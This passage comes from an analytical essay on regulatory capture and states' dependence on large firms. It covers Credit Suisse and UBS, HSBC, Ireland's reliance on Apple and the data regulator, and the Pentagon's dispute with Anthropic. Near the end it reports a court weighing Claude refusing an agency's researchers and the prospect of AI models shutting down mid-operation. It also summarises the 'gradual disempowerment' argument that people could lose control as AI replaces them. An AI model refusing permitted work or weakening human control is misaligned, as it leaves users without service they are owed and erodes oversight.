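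Lax supervision explains the collapse of Credit Suisse less well than it explains WaMu's. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, made 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, according to Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*. It also brought 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank from 2012 until the rescue. These are FINMA's own counts, and they don't show whether its supervision was effective. According to FINMA (2023), failed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors led clients to lose confidence and withdraw their money, until the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency in mid-March 2023.

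On paper, Credit Suisse was ready for resolution. The Swiss regulator FINMA had given its resolution planning full marks only months earlier, as Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported. The government instead arranged for UBS, the other large Swiss bank, to buy it, with public money behind the deal. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said the possible economic damage left her little choice, and that she was not willing to let Switzerland be the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, defended the Swiss decision but concluded that resolution would have been possible, as finews.asia's *FSB* reported.

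In 1984 the authorities judged the legal alternative to a rescue too dangerous, in 2008 it did not cover the whole group, and in 2023 it was available but had never been tried on a bank of that kind. The last problem is hard to solve with better law, because each government would prefer that another try the procedure first, and it has to decide within days, while depositors are leaving.

### What an expected rescue is worth

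Lenders who expect a bank to be rescued have less reason to worry about its risks, so they charge it less interest. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, critics argued this after the bank's 1984 rescue, and added that such banks would take more risk and rely on bailouts if they lost money.

A simplified formula shows how large the advantage could be. The extra interest that lenders need in order to cover their expected losses is roughly

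s = d × l × (1 − r)

where d is the chance that the bank fails in a given year, l is the share of the loan that lenders would lose, and r is the chance that the government rescues them. The numbers below are invented. They assume that l is 50 percent and that a protected bank has an r of 80 percent.

| Conditions | d | Extra interest, no rescue expected | Extra interest, rescue expected | Yearly saving on $100 billion of debt |
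|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.02% | $80 million |
| Strained | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | $800 million |
| Panic | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | $2 billion |

A bank too small to expect a rescue pays the higher rate. Two such banks could therefore lower their borrowing costs by merging into one large enough to expect a rescue, even if it worked no better than they had separately. The formula also shows why the critics worried about risk. If a bank doubles d from 2 to 4 percent, it pays 1 percentage point more on its debt if it is unprotected, but only 0.2 points more if it is protected.

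Nobody can observe r directly, so economists have to estimate what a large bank would pay if lenders expected no help. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its 2014 *Global Financial Stability Report*, estimated that the expectation of help was worth up to $70 billion a year to the most important banks in the United States around 2012, and up to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area. The same year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Large Bank Holding Companies*, which used 42 statistical models of bond prices. In all of them, larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, larger banks paid more than smaller ones in 2011 to 2013.

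The two results conflict less than they seem to. The IMF combined several methods, including one based on the support that credit-rating agencies assumed, while the GAO compared the actual borrowing costs of large and small banks. A guarantee is also worth more when a bank is closer to failing, as the table shows, so it can look worthless in a calm year. When the GAO's researchers applied 2008 levels of credit risk to their 2013 models, many of the models again showed an advantage for large banks. Comparisons with small banks can also mislead because a large bank's bonds are easier to resell, which lowers its interest costs whether or not anyone expects a bailout.

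Later work points to a smaller borrowing advantage. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Berndt, Duffie and Zhu compared banks' borrowing costs with their risk of insolvency before and after Lehman's failure, and estimated that investors had come to think a bailout much less likely. The estimate depends on their model of insolvency risk, and it reflects investors' beliefs rather than what governments would do.

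### What the reforms changed

After 2008, regulators tried to make it more expensive for banks to be large. The largest international banks must now hold extra capital, starting at 1 percent of their risk-weighted assets and rising with their size and their links to other institutions. This counters the funding advantage of size, since a bank that grows has to raise more of its money from shareholders. These banks must also write living wills, or plans for winding themselves down.

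The FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021) found that large banks had become more resilient and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. Large banks' funding advantage had shrunk since the crisis but not disappeared, and some obstacles to resolution remained. Two years later, Credit Suisse failed after a run, although it had reported capital well above the minimum until its last weeks and its living will had received top marks. This single failure does not show that the reforms are useless, because they may have prevented others, but it suggests that a capital ratio measured on paper may overstate what a bank can use in a crisis. The Swiss government decided to fix one such weakness.

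### UBS and the Swiss parliament

UBS's balance sheet is larger than Switzerland's yearly economic output, according to cash.ch's *Insider*. UBS was the obvious domestic buyer when Credit Suisse was failing. Now that UBS has taken over Credit Suisse, Switzerland depends on one very large bank instead of two, and it has no obvious domestic buyer if UBS fails.

The dispute concerns UBS's foreign subsidiaries. The Swiss parent bank now covers about 45 percent of their value with Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is mostly money from shareholders and retained profits, and may finance the rest with debt. If the subsidiaries lose $10 billion in value, the parent is left $5.5 billion short, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Implementation of too-big-to-fail measures* (2026). Credit Suisse had the same problem. It could not save itself by selling foreign businesses,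 because selling them at a loss would have used up capital that the parent needed. In April 2026 the government therefore proposed that CET1 capital should cover the subsidiaries' full value, which would leave no shortfall after such a loss.

The government had already made some concessions. About a third of those who replied to its consultation supported the plan, others wanted changes, and various banking and business associations, some cantons and two political parties rejected it, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026). The government then softened its rule on software, which banks count among their assets, and postponed two other measures. Its estimate of the extra capital UBS would need fell from $26 billion to $20 billion, partly because of these changes and partly because the bank's foreign subsidiaries had shrunk.

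UBS still objected, calling the package "extreme" and out of line with other countries, and put its cost at $22 billion, according to Swissinfo. The government answered that the shortfall was about $9 billion because UBS already held more capital than required, and it proposed giving the bank seven years to make up the difference. The Swiss National Bank (2026) and FINMA (2026) both backed the government.

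Two experts hired by the government disagreed about how much each additional $10 billion of capital would cost UBS. One estimated about $320 million a year, reasoning that lenders and shareholders would accept lower returns from a safer bank. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimated $560 million a year. It assumed that UBS's debt would get no cheaper, partly because lenders already counted on an unspoken state guarantee. If lenders do count on one, some of the cost that UBS objects to would cover a risk that taxpayers now bear without being paid for it.

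Parliament moved only a little towards the bank. In September 2026 the upper house voted by 29 to 16 for 90 percent cover (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). In November a lower-house committee backed the same figure by 13 votes to 12, with a large minority in favour of 80 percent, and rejected full cover by 17 to 7 (Realtid, *Bakslag för UBS*). UBS estimated that this version would require about $16 billion in extra capital. The full lower house was due to vote in December, and the Social Democrats had hinted at a referendum if parliament softened the rules (The Business Times, *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*).

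Throughout the dispute, there was talk of UBS leaving Switzerland. While the requirement still stood at $26 billion, UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, privately discussed a move to the United States with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, to put pressure on the Swiss government, according to a Financial Times report carried by Swissinfo. Three days later the chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, told a conference that UBS had "never, ever threatened to leave the country", as The Daily Upside reported. After the vote in the upper house, senior leaders again discussed combining with a foreign bank, according to *UBS considers an exit from Switzerland* (Hoffman, 2026). In October Artisan Partners, an American investment firm, urged UBS to leave and claimed that the rules could cost shareholders $36 billion.

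By mid-November, people inside UBS were telling Reuters that they expected to lose and saw little more to gain from lobbying. The bank planned to present its options, including moving its headquarters, in February 2027. Blick doubted in its *Medienbericht* that anyone could settle the question of a move so quickly. A move would take years and need approval from shareholders and from regulators in more than one country.

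By the standard for capture, this looks like ordinary lobbying with modest results. The concession on software brought the Swiss rule into line with the European Union's, and the government could defend it in public. The threat to leave may have helped to bring 100 percent down to 90, although no document shows this. The bank's size also weakens that threat, because if UBS left, Switzerland would lose taxes and jobs but also much of the risk of having to rescue a bank bigger than the Swiss economy.

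### HSBC and the fear of a criminal charge

*A Bank Too Big to Jail* (2016) summarises accusations that HSBC, a British bank, laundered nearly $900 million for drug traffickers and processed payments for Cuba, Iran and other countries under American sanctions. In December 2012 the US Justice Department settled the case with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the firm pays and reforms. HSBC paid, accepted an outside monitor and avoided a conviction. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017.

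In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He said prosecutors were hearing that a charge would hurt the national economy and perhaps the world's. Two months later he told a House committee that no bank was too big to prosecute.

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee spent the next three years investigating the HSBC decision. They had to use subpoenas and eventually obtained internal Treasury records, as Byrnes recounts. Their report of July 2016 concluded that Holder had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute because he feared serious consequences for the financial system. It also accused him of misleading Congress, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Claims Eric Holder Misled on Decision Not to Prosecute HSBC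 Bank*. Britain, which stood to lose most from HSBC's conviction, had put pressure on the American government. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, had warned it about the effects of a prosecution, as Black (2016) describes in *US Justice Department blocked prosecution of HSBC bank*.

The staff were political opponents of Holder's administration, and the committee never officially adopted their report, according to a note at the head of the copy in *Too big to jail / Too big to nail* (2016). But they used the government's own records, and Holder's answer in March 2013 fits their account of his motive. The evidence that officials feared a crisis is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish whether that fear was justified.

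Their fear had some legal basis. After a money-laundering conviction, American law requires the OCC to consider revoking a national bank's charter, and that threat could cause a run on the bank long before the OCC decided. Prosecutors also remembered Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after they charged it with obstructing justice. A jury convicted the firm, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing was left of it.

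In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff examined how typical Andersen's case was by tracing what happened to the publicly traded companies convicted in American federal courts between 2001 and 2010. He found none that went out of business because of its conviction.

Markoff's findings are good evidence against the claim that a conviction usually destroys a company, but weaker evidence about HSBC. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and may have given deferred prosecution agreements to the firms they thought most fragile, keeping them out of the sample. Few of the companies in it resembled a global bank. Later cases partly fill this gap. In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping American clients evade taxes, and the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking sanctions. Both kept operating, and the run on Credit Suisse came nine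 years later. The authorities had worked out in advance how the banks could keep their licences, so the pleas show that a government can convict a large bank safely with preparation, but perhaps not without it.

Financial stability is an even worse explanation for not prosecuting individuals. A bank can replace an executive who goes to prison, and the trial of a few managers seems unlikely to have caused a run on HSBC. Yet the 2012 settlement brought no charges against any of them. Prosecutors may have lacked proof, as they often do when responsibility is spread across a large organisation.

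### What is peculiar to banks

Banks differ from other firms most clearly in their exposure to runs. A bank borrows money that it must repay on demand and lends it for years, so it can fail within days even if its loans would eventually have been repaid. Officials announced the rescue of Continental eight days after Reuters asked about the rumours, and Swiss officials arranged the sale of Credit Suisse over a weekend. A manufacturer or an airline that cannot pay its debts can file for bankruptcy, stop paying its old creditors and keep serving customers while a court sorts out the claims. When the American government rescued General Motors in 2009, it put the company through bankruptcy and the factories kept working. A bank cannot easily do the same, because many of its customers are its creditors.

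Contagion is also much stronger in banking, where one firm's debts are other firms' assets. Kathleen Day, who wrote a history of American financial crises, told Marketplace (2023) that "too big to fail" should be "too essential to fail", because credit and people's savings have a "domino effect". In other industries, the failure of a large customer can ruin its suppliers, but it rarely makes the suppliers' other customers panic, as depositors at similar banks did in 1984 and 2008.

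The directors of Continental told officials that strictness would kill the firm and that the officials would be blamed. The same threat would work in any industry if the firm matters and nobody knows what would happen without it. HSBC's protection would also partly apply outside banking. If convicted, an accounting firm may lose its right to audit and a defence contractor may be barred from government contracts, and these automatic consequences may hurt them more than the fine.

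Firms can borrow at lower rates wherever lenders expect a government to step in, even if they take no deposits. Whether lenders expect this for AI companies is a question for later. An AI-run firm that borrowed little and took no deposits would not be exposed to runs, so a state could take longer to decide what to do about it. But the extra time helps only if someone else can supply what the firm supplies. The Swiss government left itself fewer alternatives when it let UBS, the country's largest bank, take over Credit Suisse, its second largest.

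## Ireland: a state whose revenue comes from a few companies

Ireland depends on tax from a handful of foreign companies, including Apple and Microsoft. If one of them moved its profits elsewhere or earned less, the government could run short of money for hospitals and pensions. Switzerland also depends on a large company, UBS, but its government worries that it might have to rescue the bank.

Ireland collected €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of all its tax revenue, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026) from Revenue, the tax authority. That figure excludes the back taxes Apple paid after losing a court case. In the first eleven months of 2026, receipts reached €34.7 billion, 18 percent more than a year earlier, The Irish Times reported in *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). Part of the rise came from a new minimum rate of 15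 percent for large multinationals, which had paid 12.5 percent.

Ten corporate groups paid 59 percent of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, up from 32 percent for the ten largest in 2008, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the state's budget watchdog. The council estimates that three groups paid about 43 percent in 2025, and The Journal's *It wouldn’t take much to wobble the country’s finances right now* identifies them as Apple, Microsoft and the American drug company Eli Lilly. The shares have to be estimated because the groups do not publish figures for each subsidiary. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, puts the top three's share at 46 percent for 2024 and calls the estimates "much cruder than we would like".

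If the estimate for 2025 is right, three companies pay about 13 percent of Irish tax revenue. Washington Mutual paid a similar share of its regulator's fees, but only that agency stood to lose the money. If Apple moved its profits out of Ireland, the whole state would lose the tax revenue.

The government has made itself more exposed by spending the money. Its Department of Finance classes €18.8 billion of the 2026 receipts as "excess", meaning that activity in the Irish economy cannot explain them. Without that money, the state would run a deficit of almost €11 billion. The government has set up savings funds, but it plans to save only one euro in six of corporation tax, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). A government that has put the money into permanent spending would have to cut services or raise other taxes quickly if it lost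 a big taxpayer, whereas large savings could give it years to adjust.

The receipts can also fall without any enforcement. The ten groups that paid the most in 2022 paid €13.6 billion that year and €11.6 billion the next. Total receipts still rose because other groups happened to pay more. Cronin estimates that one drug company dropped out of the top three when its profits fell, and that another happened to take its place.

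### The Apple case

In 1991 and 2007 the Irish tax authority issued rulings for two Apple subsidiaries, agreeing in advance how to calculate their tax. Both were incorporated in Ireland but not resident there for tax, so they owed Irish tax only on the profits of their Irish branches. The rulings let them assign the profits from licences on Apple's intellectual property to "head offices" outside Ireland. Most of what Apple earned outside the Americas went through these companies. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, said in the European Commission's *State aid* (2016) that Apple's tax rate on its European profits had fallen from 1 percent in 2003 to 0.005 percent in 2014, or €50 on each €1 million of profit.

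When the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened its investigation in 2014, it quoted the notes of a 1990 meeting between Apple's representatives and the tax authority. Apple's representatives had mentioned, as background, that the company was by then the largest employer in the Cork area. An employer that large can put pressure on officials without making a threat.

On 30 August 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings were illegal state aid, a selective favour that distorts competition, and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion. Ireland collected a little over €7 billion in corporation tax from all companies that year. Yet the finance minister, Michael Noonan, announced on the day of the decision that he would seek to appeal. A few ministers from outside the main parties hesitated, and the government promised a review of corporation tax, as The Journal's *Noonan claims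 Apple ruling an "attack" on Ireland's corporate tax regime* reported. On 2 September the cabinet decided unanimously to go to court. Ireland still had to collect the money during the case, and held it in escrow, an account that neither side could spend from.

In the Irish Government's *Minister Noonan disagrees profoundly with Commission on Apple*, Noonan argued that Apple had paid the full tax due, that the EU should not use competition rules to override a country's tax system, and that the Commission accepted that other countries might claim part of the money. He also wanted to show investors that Ireland remained "an attractive and stable location of choice."

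In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the order because the Commission had not proved that Apple enjoyed a selective advantage. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed this on 10 September 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tax rulings* (2024), the Irish branches' activities had to be compared with those of the subsidiaries' own head offices, not with those of Apple's parent company in the United States. The Commission had found that these head offices existed only on paper, so the profits belonged to the branches. Apple owed €14.1 billion with interest, according to eolas Magazine's *Apple must pay €14.1 billion to Ireland in ‘final judgement’ decision*. The state booked €10.9 billion of Apple's money in 2024 and €1.7 billion in 2025, according to the broadcaster RTÉ.

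The appeal makes more sense if Ireland feared losing its other multinationals as well as Apple, since the €13 billion was worth many years of Apple's ordinary Irish tax at the time. Ireland offered multinationals a low tax rate and the assurance that it would not reopen the tax rulings it had agreed with them. If the government had collected Apple's back taxes without appealing, every other company would have wondered whether its own rulings were secure.

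Ministers may instead have appealed because they sincerely thought the Commission was wrong. The General Court agreed with them in 2020, so their case was at least plausible. Either motive would have led them to appeal, and no document shows how much weight each had. The tax rulings look more like capture than the appeal does, because Apple asked for them and other taxpayers bore the cost. Even there, officials may have thought that jobs in Cork were worth more to the public than the tax.

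The companies did not leave after the judgment. Corporation tax excluding Apple's arrears grew by 17 percent in 2025, although some of that growth came from exports that companies had rushed to the United States ahead of tariffs. This does not prove that Noonan's fear was baseless in 2016, because by 2024 Ireland had spent eight years in court on Apple's side, and investors could see that the EU had forced it to collect the tax.

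### The data regulator

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. When a company operates across Europe, the law gives the leading role to the regulator of the country where the company has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that regulator is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). The Irish state funds the DPC, and some of the companies the DPC oversees are among the state's largest taxpayers.

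Critics soon accused the DPC of leniency. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (2021), a campaign group, claimed in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The DPC disputed how the group had counted. Stronger evidence comes from the other European regulators, which can object to draft Irish decisions. If the two sides can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, makes a binding decision.

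| Case and year of final decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information to users (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, use of data for advertising (2023) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, use of data for advertising (2023) | €18 million to €23 million | €180 million |
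| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In the two advertising cases, the DPC and the board disagreed about the law as well as the amount of the fines. Meta argued that it did not need users' consent to show them personalised advertisements because the advertisements were part of its contract with them. The DPC's draft accepted that this could be lawful, but the board disagreed. In the last case, the DPC wanted to order Meta to stop the transfers but thought a fine as well would be disproportionate, and the board insisted on a fine. The board had also told the DPC to open a new investigation into Meta's use of data. The DPC sued to annul that instruction and lost in the General Court in January 2025.

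The table leaves out the cases in which nobody objected, so it can't show how the DPC behaves in general. The other regulators' countries, such as Germany and France, also stood to lose few jobs and little tax revenue from a large fine on Meta. Those regulators may therefore have erred towards harshness, just as Ireland's might err towards leniency because its economy has more to lose.

Since then the DPC has imposed large fines without being overruled. It fined LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, €310 million in October 2024 and Meta €251 million that December. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over access from China to Europeans' data. No other regulator objected to the draft decisions. The companies have paid very little so far because they appeal, and the DPC cannot collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it.

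### Dependence or another cause

If dependence explained the DPC's record, the DPC would probably be gentlest with the largest taxpayers. There is a little evidence for this. By the end of 2025 it had announced no large fine against Apple itself or against Google, while Meta had received several. But Meta and TikTok make their money by using personal data to sell advertising, and attract more complaints for that reason. The DPC also fined LinkedIn, which is owned by Microsoft, one of the three companies thought to pay the most tax.

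A shortage of money and staff accounts for some of the delay. The Irish data regulator had a budget of under €2 million in 2014, and four years later it had to police some of the world's largest technology companies for the whole EU. The companies could afford to contest every step. The government has since raised the budget more than tenfold. This doesn't rule out deliberate leniency, since a government can go easy on companies by underfunding their regulator, but a state determined to protect them would be unlikely to have paid for the investigations that led to the fines.

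The regulator may also have shared some of the companies' outlook. It said for years that it preferred to work with companies to prevent problems, and it read Meta's contract generously. In 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Meta, as one of its three commissioners. Campaigners objected, but the studies of American bank regulators and SEC lawyers suggest that such a career alone is poor evidence of leniency.

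The best argument against dependence as the whole explanation is that the DPC became stricter between 2021 and 2025, while corporation tax receipts more than doubled. Luxembourg, which is much smaller than Ireland and hosts Amazon's European headquarters, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. Dependence may still have made the DPC more cautious at first. Once the board had shown that it would raise low fines, lenient draft decisions did little for the companies and embarrassed the DPC.

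Ireland has also refused these companies things they wanted. Data centres used 22 percent of its electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. Until late 2025 an effective moratorium stopped new ones around Dublin because the grid could not supply more, however much tax the companies paid.

International agreement made it easier for Ireland to adopt the minimum tax, because a company gains little by leaving to avoid a minimum that most other likely destinations also apply. Ireland refused to sign the deal in July 2021 and joined that October, after negotiators had changed "at least 15 percent" to "15 percent". The higher rate has so far brought in more money, about €2 billion in 2026 by one tax adviser's estimate.

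The same reasoning applies to the Apple order and the DPC's fines. In the enforcement condition, Ireland's expected loss is large because a company can move to the Netherlands. The EU as a whole loses nothing from such a move, and the company cannot escape the EU's rules without giving up its European customers.

### When a state does not need its citizens' taxes

Political scientists have long studied states funded by money their citizens did not earn. The resource curse is the finding that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments or weaker economies than countries without them. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested this happens because oil money lets a government tax lightly, which gives people less reason to demand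 a say in how it spends, and also lets it buy support and pay for a larger security force.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Comparing different countries can mislead, because a badly governed country may depend on oil only because no other industry could grow there. So they followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm begins only around the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits, which governments took over when they nationalised the industry. If they are right, the political effect depends on how much of the money reaches the government, and from whom.

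Ireland does not fit this pattern well, because its government still needs people to have jobs. Income tax brought in €36.6 billion in 2025, more than corporation tax. The ten largest groups of corporate taxpayers do employ relatively few people, though, with about 43,000 jobs on their payrolls that year in a country with almost 2.9 million people at work.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes what would happen if AI could do most work more cheaply than people. Companies would stop hiring, starting with junior staff, and wages would no longer be the main source of tax. The state would instead get its revenue from the companies that own AI and the computers it runs on. It would then have less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, because it would no longer get a return on doing so, much as an oil state can neglect its schools without losing revenue. People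 would also lose the power to bargain by withholding their work.

Replacing workers with AI would also make enforcement harder. If Apple left Ireland today, the government could recover part of the lost revenue by taxing workers more. It could not do that if AI had replaced most of them, so losing a company of Apple's current size would hurt more.

There are good objections to this argument. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote. The evidence for the resource curse is disputed, and the worst cases had weak institutions before they found oil. Oil is also found in only a few places, whereas many companies might supply similar AI and compete away the profits, leaving the gains with customers, whom the state could tax. This last objection is the most important, because if AI becomes an ordinary, competitive industry, no single company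 could use its taxes as leverage. Drago and Laine would partly agree, since they propose spreading AI widely to bring about this outcome.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over these roles, that check weakens, even if no AI system plots against anyone. The losses reinforce one another, because companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence the state, which can then write rules that favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control over their future in this way.

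One reply is that if every citizen also had a capable AI assistant that understood the law and pursued their interests, people might watch their government more closely than they can now. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even a loyal assistant can leave its user worse off overall, because competition pushes everyone to hand over more decisions. That is plausible, but it assumes that voters who see this happening cannot agree on a law to stop it. The paper also gives no way to tell how fast this would happen, which matters because institutions adapt better to slow changes.

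### Norway

Norway is the usual counter-example to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits there. The state also owns two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer, and holds direct stakes in many fields. It puts its oil income into a fund worth about $2 trillion, and its budget rule aims to limit spending to the fund's expected return, about 3 percent a year.

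Oil companies stay because they can deduct what they invest, so the state bears most of the cost as well as taking most of the revenue. Suppose a company puts 100 into a field and gets back 130. With a 78 percent tax, the state in effect pays 78 of the cost and takes 78 percent of the 130, so the company spends 22 and receives 28.6. That is a 30 percent return, the same as without the tax. The real system is slightly less generous, but a field worth developing before tax is usually still worth developing after it.

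Ireland could not copy this, because a company that dislikes the rate can report its profit in another country. A company cannot move an oil field, and if it leaves, Equinor or a competitor can take over the licence. Norway can therefore replace any single company fairly easily, but it still depends on oil. Replacing the industry would be much harder, and Norway continues to offer new areas for exploration despite its climate commitments.

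Drago and Laine count Norway as a country that escaped the curse and credit its institutions. Those institutions explain why Norway saved its oil money, but the fact that companies could not move the oil fields to another country explains just as well why it could collect so much.

### Loudoun County

Tax revenue from the AI industry itself matters most to some local governments. Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centres, about 200 of them. They run ordinary internet services as well as AI, but demand for AI now drives much of the construction. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (2024), found in *Data Centers in Virginia* that data centres supplied 31 percent of the county's revenue, by far the highest share among the places it studied. Because few people work in them, the county needs to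 build few new schools or roads to serve them.

Homeowners have gained directly. In 2025 the county cut its property tax from 86.5 to 80.5 cents per $100 of a home's value. The cut makes the dependence harder to reverse, because if the county lost its data centres, it would have to raise the tax on every voter who owned a house.

Even so, after complaints about noise, power lines and buildings close to homes, the county's elected board tightened its rules in March 2025. It ended the rule that let companies build data centres in some areas without a public hearing, and each new one now needs the board's approval. The board could be strict because the change affected only future data centres, and the existing ones would keep bringing in revenue.

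The buildings cannot move, but much of the tax falls on the computers inside them, which lose value within a few years. If companies stopped replacing the computers, the revenue would shrink. In 2021 the county received far less from this tax than it had budgeted, even though no company had threatened the county.

Loudoun has a say over land, noise and local taxes, but not over what AI companies build or sell. It is a test of whether a government can refuse companies that fund almost a third of its budget. So far it can, at least over where they put new buildings.

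## Anthropic, SpaceX and Nvidia: suppliers the United States government needs

Unlike Ireland, the United States doesn't get a large share of its taxes from any single company, but it relies on a few companies for things it can't easily buy elsewhere. Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that the military has used on its classified networks. SpaceX launches most American satellites and the astronauts who go to the International Space Station. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI, and by 2026 its share price could move the whole stock market. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration fought with Anthropic and SpaceX, and had to decide how hard to press Nvidia over chips smuggled to China.

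### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and signed similar ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and the two sides failed to reach an agreement after months of negotiation.

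In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president order companies to put national security work first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. But they are less contradictory than they look, because an official might think that the military needed Claude that month and also that it should stop relying on it.

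On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts. Agencies have traditionally used this power against hostile or compromised suppliers, according to the National Law Review. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called its use against Anthropic unprecedented. Hegseth relied on two laws, a section of Title 10, which governs the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the designation under both laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

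In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the Title 10 designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military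 operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. It rejected the claim of retaliation because it saw the conflict as a dispute over a contract term.

The judges disagreed mainly about intent. Lin had held that Title 10 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The appeals court did not dispute this, but held that FASCSA has no such requirement, while the dissenting judge thought it does. If the majority's reading stands, FASCSA would be easier to apply to an AI-run firm than Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because it requires no proof of intent and asks only whether the product could fail when the government needs it.

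Anthropic said on the day of the ruling that it was considering its options, including review by the full appeals court. The FASCSA designation remains in force unless a court or the Pentagon changes it, and Lin's injunction protects the company's other business. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in sales.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon months. Trump's order of 27 February gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks the same day, but soldiers and analysts still had to move their work to another model. An internal Pentagon memo in March allowed exemptions for critical work with no good alternative. More than seven months after Hegseth's finding, the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe. The Pentagon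 may have been finding Claude hard to remove, or its lawyers may have been waiting for the courts. Letters telling certain contractors to remove Claude may also have made the order largely unnecessary.

The government also used an export-control order in June 2026 to suspend Anthropic's newest models, then lifted it within weeks. The short suspension is consistent with the state being unable to do without the models for long, but it is equally consistent with a narrow concern that Anthropic soon resolved.

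The government punished Anthropic for insisting on stricter limits than the government wanted, so this isn't a case of a firm escaping a rule meant to protect the public. It does show that the state was willing to lose a supplier when OpenAI, Google and xAI sold something similar. The state also reduced its dependence early. Excluding Anthropic would have been much harder if the military had relied on Claude for another five years.

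### SpaceX

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans win the 2024 election, then worked in the White House for several months. The two men fell out publicly on 5 June 2025. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions of dollars was to cancel Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours.

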